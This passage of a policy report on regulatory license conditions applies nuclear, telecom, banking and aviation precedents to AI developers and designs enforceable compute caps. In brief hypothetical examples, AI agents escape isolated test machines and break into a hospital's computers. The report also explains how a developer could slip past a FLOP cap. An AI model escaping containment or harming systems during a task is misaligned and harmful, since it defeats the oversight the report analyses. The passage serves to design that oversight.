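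The Court limited that effect two years later. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains the June 4, 2026, decision, in which eight of the nine justices upheld the way the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues fines. The FCC had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million for mishandling customers' location data. A company can ignore an FCC fine, and the government then gets the money only if the Justice Department sues and wins at a trial where a jury can decide the facts from scratch. The company owes no interest in the meantime, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against it in other proceedings. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its penalties directly, for example from a person's wages.

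*Jarkesy* matters less for license conditions than for fines. An order to disconnect test machines from the internet resembles an injunction, which judges have traditionally granted without a jury. A condition requiring a developer to pay $50 million into a government safety fund would be much riskier, because a court could treat the payment as a fine.

For actual fines, Congress could copy the FCC's system or require the regulator to go straight to court. The FRONTIER Act takes the second approach for many breaches by letting the Attorney General sue. The NRC's position is less certain because, although the Attorney General has to sue to collect an unpaid NRC fine, the Atomic Energy Act doesn't expressly guarantee the company a fresh trial.

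The FCC's system would make it harder for an AI regulator to escalate its response to repeated breaches. Suppose a regulator fines a developer for skipping a test. The developer doesn't pay and skips another test a year later. If the law bars the regulator from using the unpaid fine against the developer, the regulator probably can't cite that fine as a first offense when it tightens the license. It would have to prove again that the developer skipped the earlier test. The regulator should therefore record the facts behind each breach in a form it can use later, whatever happens to the fine.

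### Notice before a suspension

Before an agency begins proceedings to suspend, revoke, withdraw or annul a license, the Administrative Procedure Act requires it to give the holder written notice of the facts that may justify doing so (5 U.S.C. 558(c)). The agency must also give the holder a chance to show that it is complying or to start complying. A developer that had carelessly filed three late incident reports might get a letter and a month to set up an on-call team. If that solved the problem, the agency normally couldn't suspend the license over those reports.

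The agency can skip these steps if the holder acted willfully or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". The NRC relies on nearly the same two grounds to make an order effective immediately, and it cites section 558(c) as express authority for such orders. A developer that deliberately skipped a biological weapons test or hid a training run would have acted willfully, so it couldn't insist on advance notice, though it would still have a constitutional right to a fair hearing at some point.

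It is less clear whether a very tight condition counts as a suspension, because the Act's definitions support both answers. "Licensing" includes the "limitation, amendment, modification, or conditioning" of a license. Section 558(c)'s advance notice requirement does not list any of these, so Congress apparently chose not to require notice for new conditions. But the Act also defines a license as "the whole or a part of" a permission. An agency that forbids all training for six months has arguably suspended part of a developer's license to train and sell models.

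A sensible test of whether a condition amounts to a suspension is whether the company can still do the licensed work on a meaningful scale. A developer that has to isolate its test machines can still do that work. A developer capped at 10^26 FLOP per model probably could too, even if competitors were training larger models, because it could still build useful ones. A cap of 10^23 FLOP would effectively suspend a company that trains frontier models.

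An agency that isn't sure whether notice is required can give it anyway. Ten days' warning does little harm unless a dangerous model is already in training or in use, and then the safety exception should apply. Section 558(c) wouldn't have helped Anthropic in June 2026, because of the Act's exemption for export controls.

### Weighing a compute cap

The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without "due process of law", and a license that an agency can take away only for cause usually counts as property. To decide how much process is due, courts generally use three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had been receiving disability benefits, and the government stopped them after reviewing medical reports and a questionnaire. The Supreme Court held that Eldridge wasn't entitled to a full hearing until after the payments stopped. It weighed:

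- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of extra safeguards

Suppose an employee reveals that a developer has trained a model in secret. The developer has now started another run on 100,000 H100s, which will use 3 × 10^26 FLOP in about 87 days. The regulator wants to cap the run at 10^26 FLOP, which the developer will reach on day 29. A full hearing would take 60 days.

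The developer's interest is substantial. If the cap takes effect before the hearing, the run stops on day 29, a month before the hearing ends. If all the chips sit idle for that month and each could have earned $2 an hour, the developer loses about $150 million. It would lose less if it used the chips to serve customers, but perhaps much more if a competitor's model took its place in the market. But it can still sell its existing models, which limits its hardship. The Court saw Eldridge's hardship as similarly limited. It had earlier required a hearing before the government stopped welfare payments, because a recipient might have nothing else to live on, but disability benefits didn't depend on financial need.

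The risk of a mistake depends on what the two sides dispute. The regulator can work out how much computing the developer did from chip logs and electricity bills, and a hearing would add little. A hearing would help more if the developer claimed that the employee was lying, or that several small projects were separate. The regulator could get much of this benefit sooner by showing the developer its evidence and allowing three days for a written reply, which should catch simple errors such as counting the same chips twice. During those three days, the run would use only about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the cap.

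The government's interest is strongest here because waiting would defeat the purpose of the cap. By the end of a 60-day hearing, the run would have used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the limit. The regulator could then order the developer to delete the weights, but it would have trouble proving that nobody had kept a copy.

The three factors therefore favor a short chance to reply, followed by an immediate cap and a prompt hearing. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that New York could suspend a racehorse trainer without a prior hearing after a horse tested positive for a drug, but held that the state violated the trainer's rights by failing to guarantee a prompt hearing afterward. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed up to 90 days between a suspended bank officer's request for a hearing and the decision. The FRONTIER Act's 30-day limit for ruling on a provisional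 order is much shorter.

The balance changes if the cap stays in place. After a year, the developer has lost far more, and the regulator has had plenty of time to hold a hearing.

### Challenging immediate effect at the NRC

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) sets out the current process for a company to challenge an order that is already in force. The company must first file sworn statements and other evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". Commission staff normally have five days to respond in writing, and the presiding officer should generally rule within 15 days.

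The company has to begin the challenge, but the staff must show that adequate evidence supports both the order and the decision to make it effective immediately. In 2005, a board of NRC judges defined adequate evidence as "reliable, probative, and substantial (but not preponderant)". Evidence is preponderant when it makes a claim more likely than not. The staff can therefore keep an order in force at this stage with solid evidence of a violation, even if that evidence might not be enough at the full hearing.

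Before 2015, the NRC's rule did not make clear who had the burden of proof when someone challenged an order's immediate effect. One of the NRC's judges raised the problem in the case of David Geisen, who had worked at the Davis-Besse plant. In January 2006, the NRC banned Geisen from the nuclear industry for five years, with immediate effect, for allegedly helping to submit information to the agency that he knew was inaccurate. Geisen never challenged the immediate effect, but the judge worried that the rule might have required him to prove that the order was baseless if he had.

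The NRC's 2015 rule confirmed that the agency's staff have the burden of persuasion. It also confirmed that the presiding officer can hear live witnesses and allow cross-examination if this would help, although neither side can use subpoenas or demand documents from the other. The agency presented these as clarifications rather than substantive changes.

Geisen's case also shows that an "immediate" measure can last for years. His ban had been in force for more than three and a half years when the NRC's judges set it aside in August 2009, because the staff hadn't proved that he knew his statements were false. A federal jury had convicted him of making false statements, but the trial judge had told jurors that they could convict if he either knew the statements were false or deliberately avoided finding out, and the verdict didn't specify which they believed. The NRC's rule on deliberate misconduct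 covered only actual knowledge, so its judges couldn't rely on the conviction.

The NRC considered adding deliberate ignorance to its rule but dropped the idea after commenters argued that the standard was too subjective to apply. An AI regulator will face the same problem when an executive claims not to have known that several small projects were really one large training run. A license condition could avoid much of the argument by requiring a named officer to check the records every month and certify the total. An officer who signed without checking would be in breach, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove what the officer knew about the run.

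The NRC's 15-day procedure would suit AI well with one change. If the developer can't demand documents, the regulator should have to hand over the test records with the order, because a dispute over a model's test results may depend on which tools the testers used and how many attempts they allowed.

### Outsiders who want stricter terms

Outsiders can't use an NRC hearing to get stricter terms, a rule that comes from a dispute over the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts. In 1982, the NRC ordered the operator, Boston Edison, to improve its management of the plant. The state's attorney general, Francis Bellotti, wanted to argue in the proceeding about whether the improvement plan went far enough. The Atomic Energy Act guarantees a hearing to anyone whose interest a license amendment may affect. But the NRC had limited the proceeding to whether its order should stand, and Bellotti didn't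 object to the order itself.

A divided appeals court sided with the NRC in *Bellotti v. NRC* (1983), partly because companies would have less incentive to accept an order if doing so could lead to a long public hearing on everything else wrong with the plant. The court also reasoned that the NRC could exclude outsiders in this way only when its order made a plant safer, so neighbors could still demand a hearing if an amendment relaxed safety requirements.

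People who want stricter terms can petition the NRC to take further action, as the local group at Indian Point did. If the agency refuses, they have little recourse, because US courts have generally presumed since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

The people excluded in a reactor case mostly live nearby. An AI model released worldwide could affect almost anyone, so giving everyone affected a right to a full hearing would be unworkable. But the case for excluding outsiders completely is much weaker, especially when the regulator and the developer have negotiated the terms in private. A law could let outsiders send written comments within two weeks of a new condition and require the regulator to answer the main ones. The condition would stay in force while the regulator responded.

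### What the UK's Upper Tribunal can review

The distinction between protection and punishment also affects how the UK's Upper Tribunal reviews FCA decisions. When a firm challenges a fine, the Tribunal decides for itself what penalty, if any, is appropriate, and the firm doesn't have to pay until the case ends. When a firm challenges a requirement under section 55L, the Tribunal can examine the facts afresh but can't write its own terms. It either dismisses the challenge or sends the decision back to the FCA with findings the FCA must follow.

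Lawyers call the second kind of review "JR plus" because it goes further than ordinary judicial review, in which a judge mainly considers whether a public body acted lawfully and reasonably. If the FCA has made a requirement effective immediately, the Tribunal can suspend it during the case, but only if the suspension wouldn't harm the people the requirement is meant to protect.

The BlueCrest case tested how much the FCA can demand through a requirement. BlueCrest Capital Management (UK) helped manage one fund for outside investors and another for the BlueCrest group's own partners and employees. According to the FCA (2025), the firm's management approved moving traders between 2011 and 2015 from the outside investors' fund to the internal one, in which the decision-makers had invested their own money. The firm didn't tell the outside investors how many traders had moved.

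The FCA used both kinds of power over the same conduct. Popplewell (2024), in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Bluecrest Capital Management (UK) LLP*, describes two notices from autumn 2021. One imposed a fine of £40,806,700. The other was a supervisory notice under section 55L. It required the firm, as a condition of keeping its permission, to compensate investors outside the US, which the FCA estimated would cost more than $700 million. (US investors received compensation through a separate settlement with the SEC.)

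BlueCrest argued that the FCA was avoiding the legal safeguards for industry-wide compensation schemes. To set up such a scheme, the FCA must show that customers suffered a loss, that the firms' wrongdoing caused it, that the firms owed the customers a duty, and that the customers could have sued. In June 2023, the Upper Tribunal held that the same four conditions applied to a requirement that a single firm pay compensation. The FCA had accused BlueCrest only of breaking the FCA's principle on conflicts of interest, and customers can't sue over a breach of that principle alone. The Tribunal therefore struck out the FCA's case for compensation.

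The Court of Appeal reversed this in October 2024. It held that section 55L concerns whether a firm is fit to keep its permission, which is separate from discipline. A firm's past conduct and its willingness to put things right can both be evidence of fitness. The four conditions didn't apply, but the FCA still had to act rationally and use the power for its proper purpose. CMS's *Court of Appeal Decision in Financial Conduct Authority v BlueCrest Capital Management* quotes the court as accepting that it will "rarely" be rational to demand compensation when none of the conditions is met.

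The court also said that the FCA can't avoid the safeguards on industry-wide schemes by imposing the same requirement on many firms one at a time, according to A&O Shearman's *Court of Appeal confirms FCA power to impose single-firm redress schemes*. An AI regulator might likewise be tempted to give every developer an identical "individual" condition to avoid the process for making a general rule.

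*UK*, a commentary by two Hogan Lovells lawyers, criticizes the judgment. It argues that the threshold is too low for a demand that could ruin a company, because the FCA only has to consider a requirement "desirable" for one of its objectives. It also points out that the FCA sought the compensation and the fine at almost the same time and for the same conduct, so BlueCrest would hardly have noticed the difference between supervision and discipline. The court relied on JR plus to protect firms, but it declined to settle exactly how far that review goes.

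The criticism of the threshold is persuasive. When a requirement costs $700 million, it seems inadequate for a tribunal to correct the FCA's factual findings but leave the FCA to choose the terms again. The complaint about timing is weaker, because one piece of misconduct can justify both compensation for victims and punishment.

The UK Supreme Court was due to hear BlueCrest's appeal in November 2025, but the two sides settled first. On October 13, 2025, the FCA publicly censured the firm and secured $101 million for investors, about a seventh of the FCA's original estimate. The FCA dropped the fine in light of BlueCrest's agreement to a voluntary requirement, according to JD Supra's *Managing “Internal” Investment Funds And Conflicts of Interest*. The requirement obliges the firm to pay the cost of running the redress scheme and report to the FCA every quarter, according to Norton Rose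 Fulbright's *Notice in a nutshell*. BlueCrest still rejects the findings, according to its statement to the Financial Times, quoted in Compliance Monitor's *BlueCrest and FCA settle $101m redress scheme, public censure but no fine*.

BlueCrest withdrew its appeal, so the Court of Appeal's broad reading of section 55L stands. The Tribunal never ruled on whether the $700 million demand was rational, so the settlement doesn't show how it would have decided.

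US and UK courts would both treat compensation for victims as more remedial than a payment to the government. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers during a test, a regulator could have a good case for making the developer pay for repairs. A US agency would first need a statute that let it order such payments.

### Four AI conditions compared

The same principles can be used to rank four conditions that a regulator might impose on an AI developer, from most remedial to most punitive.

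| Condition | What it does about a present risk | When it ends | Suitable process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the isolation of test machines | Closes the route by which agents escaped | The ban on testing ends once the fix works | Immediate effect, with a hearing afterward |
| Outside tests before the next release | Shows whether the model is dangerous | When the regulator has read the results | Immediate effect, with a deadline for the results |
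| One-year compute cap | Limits new models while inspectors check the records | On a date that may have little to do with the risk | A short chance to reply, then a hearing within weeks |
| Compute cap with no end date or exit criteria | Unclear after the original fault is fixed | When the regulator chooses | A full hearing first, except for a short emergency cap |

The isolation fix is the easiest to defend. It addresses the fault that caused the harm, and the developer can resume testing as soon as it has done the work. The regulator could impose the same condition on a developer that had never had an escape without seeming to punish it.

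Outside tests are nearly as remedial, but they can delay a model that turns out to be safe. The regulator should limit how long the testers can take. If it extended a three-week biology test to six months without a technical reason, the delay would begin to look like a penalty for having skipped the test.

The one-year cap is partly remedial and partly punitive. After secret training, the regulator has a good reason to limit new models until it can trust the developer's records. But if inspectors verify those records after four months, the other eight months protect nobody from unreliable records. Those months resemble Johnson's six-month suspension, which was fixed in length and not based on her current fitness. The regulator could avoid this by ending the cap when the records pass inspection, with one year as the maximum.

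A cap with no end date is less punitive when it includes criteria for lifting it. If the cap is "no more than 10^26 FLOP per model until inspectors have verified three months of chip records," the developer can end it by keeping honest records. Without such criteria, the developer can fix everything and still remain under the cap, perhaps while its competitors train several generations of larger models. The regulator might reply that a company that lied once will always be a risk. That could justify permanent inspections, but the regulator would need strong evidence to justify a permanent limit on what the company can build.

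To check whether any of the four conditions is remedial, a regulator can ask whether it would end soon if the developer proved today that it had fixed the problem. If it would not, the regulator is probably punishing the developer and should seek a fine instead.

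## Checking, breaking and lifting conditions

After a regulator imposes a license condition, it has to check whether the company is complying, respond if it isn't, and decide when to lift the condition. The FCA relies mostly on firms to check their own compliance. In 2024 and 2025, it fined three firms in connection with breaches of restrictions they had agreed to.

### Three restrictions that firms broke

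All three restrictions were voluntary requirements. Each barred a firm from taking on high-risk customers while it repaired weak controls against money laundering.

CB Payments belongs to the group that runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Its UK customers keep money in electronic wallets and use it to buy cryptocurrency from other companies in the group. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the FCA and CB Payments discussed the restriction for three months before it took effect at the end of October 2020.

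CB Payments planned to comply by using a software flag that would block high-risk customers' transactions. Engineers at another company in the group built the flag from an outdated draft of the restriction, so it missed four answers that should have marked a customer as high-risk. Customers could also escape the flag by changing their answers later. The firm could produce a record of only one test, in which three employees tried to open accounts.

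The firm found these faults within weeks, fixed them, and told the FCA in January 2021 that it had fully implemented the restriction. It didn't look for other faults. The flag had never worked on Coinbase Pro, one of the group's three main products, and it failed again on a trading system the group introduced in June 2022.

Staff watched a chart of the share of applicants who could use the firm's services. The share had dropped when the firm introduced the flag and then stayed level, so they believed the flag was working. But the chart couldn't show whether flagged customers were getting through. The firm discovered the main fault only after almost two years, when a customer complained to an ombudsman.

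By October 2023, the firm had served 13,416 high-risk customers, and about 31 percent of them had deposited a total of $24.9 million. Coinbase replied that the breach was unintentional and affected 0.34 percent of customers, according to FinTech Futures' *Coinbase's CB Payments unit fined £3.5m by FCA*. That percentage is a weak defense because the restriction never applied to most customers. The share of high-risk applicants the firm accepted would be more useful.

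Starling, an app-based bank, accepted its restriction in September 2021. Nobody told the engineers who had to change the bank's systems about the restriction, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). Senior managers had different ideas about who was responsible for it, and the bank had no formal program for monitoring compliance.

Ten months later, Starling found that a broken control had let 294 people open accounts after the bank had expelled them over financial crime. The bank took about a month to tell the FCA. By December 2022, a wider review had found thousands more accounts opened in breach. Daily testing from January 2023 helped bring breaches down sharply, but Starling didn't report a month without one until April 2024, more than two and a half years after the restriction began.

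Monzo, another app-based bank, had no clear definition of a high-risk customer when its restriction began in August 2020, so the restriction defined the term in 19 detailed provisions. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) describes a review by an outside law firm, which concluded that Monzo should have asked the FCA about unclear wording instead of relying on its own interpretation. Monzo also failed to apply its new checks to applications already in progress.

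In February 2021, after reporting a first breach, Monzo told the FCA that it had found no systemic problem. More breaches followed, and a full review reported many others in September. Monzo separately estimates that it may have taken on 34,262 high-risk customers because it skipped some checks or applied them to incorrect information. This estimate may overlap with the confirmed breaches in the table.

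| | CB Payments | Starling | Monzo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction began | October 2020 | September 2021 | August 2020 |
| Wrongly taken on | 13,416 customers | 49,183 customers, with 54,359 accounts | 33,039 accounts, 26,325 of them for high-risk customers |
| Time before the firm found the main problem | Almost 2 years | 10 months for the first fault, 15 for the full scale | 13 months |
| Fine | £3,503,546 | £28,959,426 | £21,091,300 |
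| What else the fine covered | Lack of care in designing and testing the controls | Faulty screening for people under sanctions | Weak crime controls before the restriction |

All three firms turned long, detailed restrictions into software without thoroughly testing it against the final wording, and none made clear who was responsible for the result. At CB Payments, no formal document set out each team's role until April 2023. CB Payments and Monzo also treated their first breaches as isolated faults when those breaches were signs of wider problems.

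The FCA's usual revenue-based formula for fines worked badly for these breaches. CB Payments earned only £3,143 from the customers it should have blocked, so the formula produced a fine of £377. The FCA added £5 million as a deterrent, then took 30 percent off because the firm settled. For Monzo's breach of its restriction, the formula produced £805,250, and the FCA added £10 million before applying the same discount.

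The FCA justified the increases partly by the low chance of detecting such breaches, since it generally relies on firms to comply. It put 321 voluntary requirements in place in the year to March 2026. Nobody can tell from three fines how many restricted firms break their terms undetected.

The fines were also slow. The FCA fined Monzo more than four months after lifting the restriction and three years after the breaches ended. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

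### The cap on Boeing's 737 MAX

In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. The cap had no end date, but the FAA would allow an increase once it was satisfied with Boeing's quality control.

In May 2024, Boeing gave the FAA a plan with six measures that the two would use to monitor production:

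- the share of employees who are proficient at their jobs
- the hours spent fixing faulty parts from suppliers and Boeing's own parts factories
- the number of parts shortages each day
- the total hours of rework on each aircraft during final assembly
- the number of unfinished jobs when an aircraft leaves the factory
- the number of quality faults found before final assembly ends

These measures track causes of bad work, such as rework and unfinished jobs. Workers are more likely to forget a bolt when they have to reopen something already closed. The FAA also sent inspectors to review the production lines, and it raised the cap to 42 a month in October 2025.

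In May 2026, the FAA approved a 737 MAX production rate of 47 a month (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*). Boeing wants to reach 52 a month in 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*) and 63 in the long term (Corry, 2026, *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate*).

The cap often wasn't what limited Boeing's output. The company didn't reach 38 a month until the spring of 2025, and its output has been slow to settle at 47 because wing production has lagged, according to Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX at 47 a Month*. It is therefore hard to know how much the cap improved quality, but it did prevent Boeing from speeding up without first showing the FAA better figures.

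The FAA can police this cap much more easily than a regulator could police a cap on FLOP. A 737 MAX is about 40 meters long, has a serial number and needs an airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it. Boeing would gain nothing by secretly building a 39th aircraft that it couldn't deliver, but an AI developer could use a secretly trained model inside the company without needing a certificate.

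Inspectors can also count aircraft without knowing how busy the factory was, whereas an estimate of FLOP depends on how heavily the chips were used. If Boeing built too many aircraft, it could park the extra ones until inspectors had checked them. A developer could lock away an oversized model's weights, but someone might already have copied them.

A regulator could make the cap easier to check, more like counting aircraft, by writing it in chip-days. At 40 percent utilization, one H100 would take about 2.9 million days to perform 10^26 FLOP. The regulator could check a cap of 2.9 million chip-days without measuring utilization, but a developer that raised its utilization to 60 percent could get 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP under the same cap. To prevent this, the regulator could calculate the cap from the highest utilization the developer could plausibly reach. If that is 60 percent, the cap would be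 about 1.9 million chip-days.

### How a condition ends

A condition can end on a fixed date, when the company meets stated criteria, or when the regulator decides.

| Ending | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Five years of outside assessments at Davis-Besse | Both sides can plan for it | The company can wait instead of improving |
| Stated criteria | Three successful siren tests in a row at Indian Point | The company can end it sooner by fixing the fault | The company may meet the criteria without fixing the underlying problem |
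| Regulator's decision | The Boeing cap | The regulator can consider problems that nobody foresaw | The regulator may delay or give in to political pressure |

The FCA lifted Monzo's restriction gradually. In December 2021, it let the bank use an improved risk-assessment tool on half of new personal applications, and in June 2023 on all of them. Meanwhile, a skilled person appointed under section 166 checked the bank's fixes. Monzo met the last of the skilled person's recommendations in November 2024, and the FCA lifted the remaining restrictions on February 26, 2025. Because the FCA acted in stages, a mistake in the new tool would at first have affected only half of these applicants.

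Starling has waited longer. According to PYMNTS's *Starling Blames Interest Rate Headwinds as Revenues Drop 6%*, its chief executive has said that the bank completed its repair program with the FCA, but the bank was still formally under the 2021 restriction. The FCA may have good reason to wait, given how long the breaches continued. Long restrictions are not unusual. For example, the Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's assets lasted more than seven years.

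If a regulator leaves a condition in place after the reason for it has gone, the company loses business for no benefit to the public. Inspectors spend time on a problem that no longer exists, and other companies have less reason to accept voluntary conditions or fix their faults quickly. Customers can also be harmed. For example, when a bank is barred from taking on high-risk customers, many people it classes as high-risk can't open an account even though they have done nothing wrong.

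Lifting a condition too early is worse when the harm is hard to reverse. A bank can close accounts that it shouldn't have opened, but a developer with 100,000 H100s could train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in about two months, possibly before the regulator realized it had lifted the cap too soon.

A period without breaches is good evidence only if it is long enough and the regulator would have noticed a breach. A developer that still has a 20 percent chance of breaking its cap in any month would get through three months without a breach about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51 percent) and six months about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 26 percent).

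If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the developer will appear clean in 90 percent of months and 53 percent of six-month periods. Waiting a full year would reduce the chance of a clean record to 28 percent. The regulator would do slightly better by catching every breach for six months than by catching half of them for twelve, and the developer would spend half as long under the cap.

The evidence should also come from someone other than the company. At Starling, some internal reports on the restriction covered how to reduce or remove it instead of whether it was working.

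### Running a compute cap

Take the developer that secretly trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Its license now limits each new model to 10^26 FLOP, with a second limit of 2 × 10^26 on all its training in a year. It has 100,000 H100s, which at 40 percent utilization can do about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP a week, almost a quarter of what the cap allows for one model. A quarterly report would arrive long after a breach, so the developer should report weekly:

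- the chip-days used at each data center and cloud account, divided into training, customer service, safety testing and idle time
- the running total for each model, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any data generated for it
- the training runs planned for the next week and any saved checkpoints they will reuse
- any new chips, accounts or training software, and any models received from affiliates

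A named officer should sign the report, and cloud providers should send their own records directly to the regulator. Once a model reaches 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the reports should be daily, because a run on all the chips would reach the cap about six days later.

The records will never match perfectly, but small gaps can add up. If the regulator ignored any weekly gap below 5 percent, the developer could hide about 6 × 10^25 FLOP over a year. The regulator should therefore also limit the total unexplained chip time over the whole period.

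The failures at the three UK firms suggest some checks before the cap takes effect. The engineers who schedule training runs need the final wording. The cap should cover runs already in progress, as Monzo's checks should have covered existing applications. Inspectors could start a small unlabeled training job to test whether the counting system detects it, and repeat this whenever the developer adds a data center or changes its software. A similar test might have revealed CB Payments' Coinbase Pro fault in 2020.

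The license should define several kinds of breach, because the regulator will need to act on bad records even if it can't prove that a model exceeded the cap. For example:

| What happens | What the developer has broken | What the regulator does next |
|---|---|---|
| A report arrives a day late for the first time | The reporting duty | Sends a warning |
| The developer can't account for 8 percent of its chip-days | The record-keeping duty | Gives it five days to explain, then stops new training runs |
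| A software fault lets a run reach 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, and the developer reports it that day | The cap | Locks the model's weights, requires a fix and considers a small fine |
| Managers let a run continue to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP | The cap, deliberately | Suspends all training, appoints an outside investigator and seeks a large fine |
| Inspectors find an unlisted data center | The duty to list all chips | Suspends all training and considers revoking the license |

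The license should also require the developer to stop a run as soon as it reaches the cap, so that the regulator doesn't need to issue a new order. After any breach, the developer should have to search for similar faults before it resumes training. CB Payments and Monzo searched for similar faults only after further breaches.

A model that the developer hasn't released may have earned nothing, so a fine based on revenue would fail here for the same reason it produced £377 for CB Payments. The regulator could instead base the fine on the cost of the extra computing. Going over the cap by 4 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 1.2 million chip-days, which would cost roughly $56 million at $2 per chip-hour. The fine should be several times that amount, because the developer might expect to escape detection and the model could be worth far more than it cost to train.

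To get the cap lifted, the developer could have to show:

- six months of reports that match the cloud providers' and power companies' records
- no breach of the cap, and a satisfactory explanation for every significant gap in the records
- that its counting system detected every unlabeled job that inspectors started
- a report from an outside reviewer, sent directly to the regulator, that the faults behind the secret training are fixed

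The regulator should have to answer an application within 14 days, the time limit in the FRONTIER Act. If the developer has met the criteria, the regulator could double both limits for three months, so that the developer can train one larger model under close supervision. It could then remove the limits. The weekly reports could continue for another year, because they take the developer little work and would help the regulator notice if the developer went back to hiding its training.

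If the developer breaks the cap during the six months, the count should restart. A late report shouldn't restart it, or the developer could remain capped for years over paperwork. The cap should expire after a year unless the regulator publishes new findings that justify renewing it. Failure to provide records should count as grounds for renewal, because otherwise the developer could withhold them until the cap expired.
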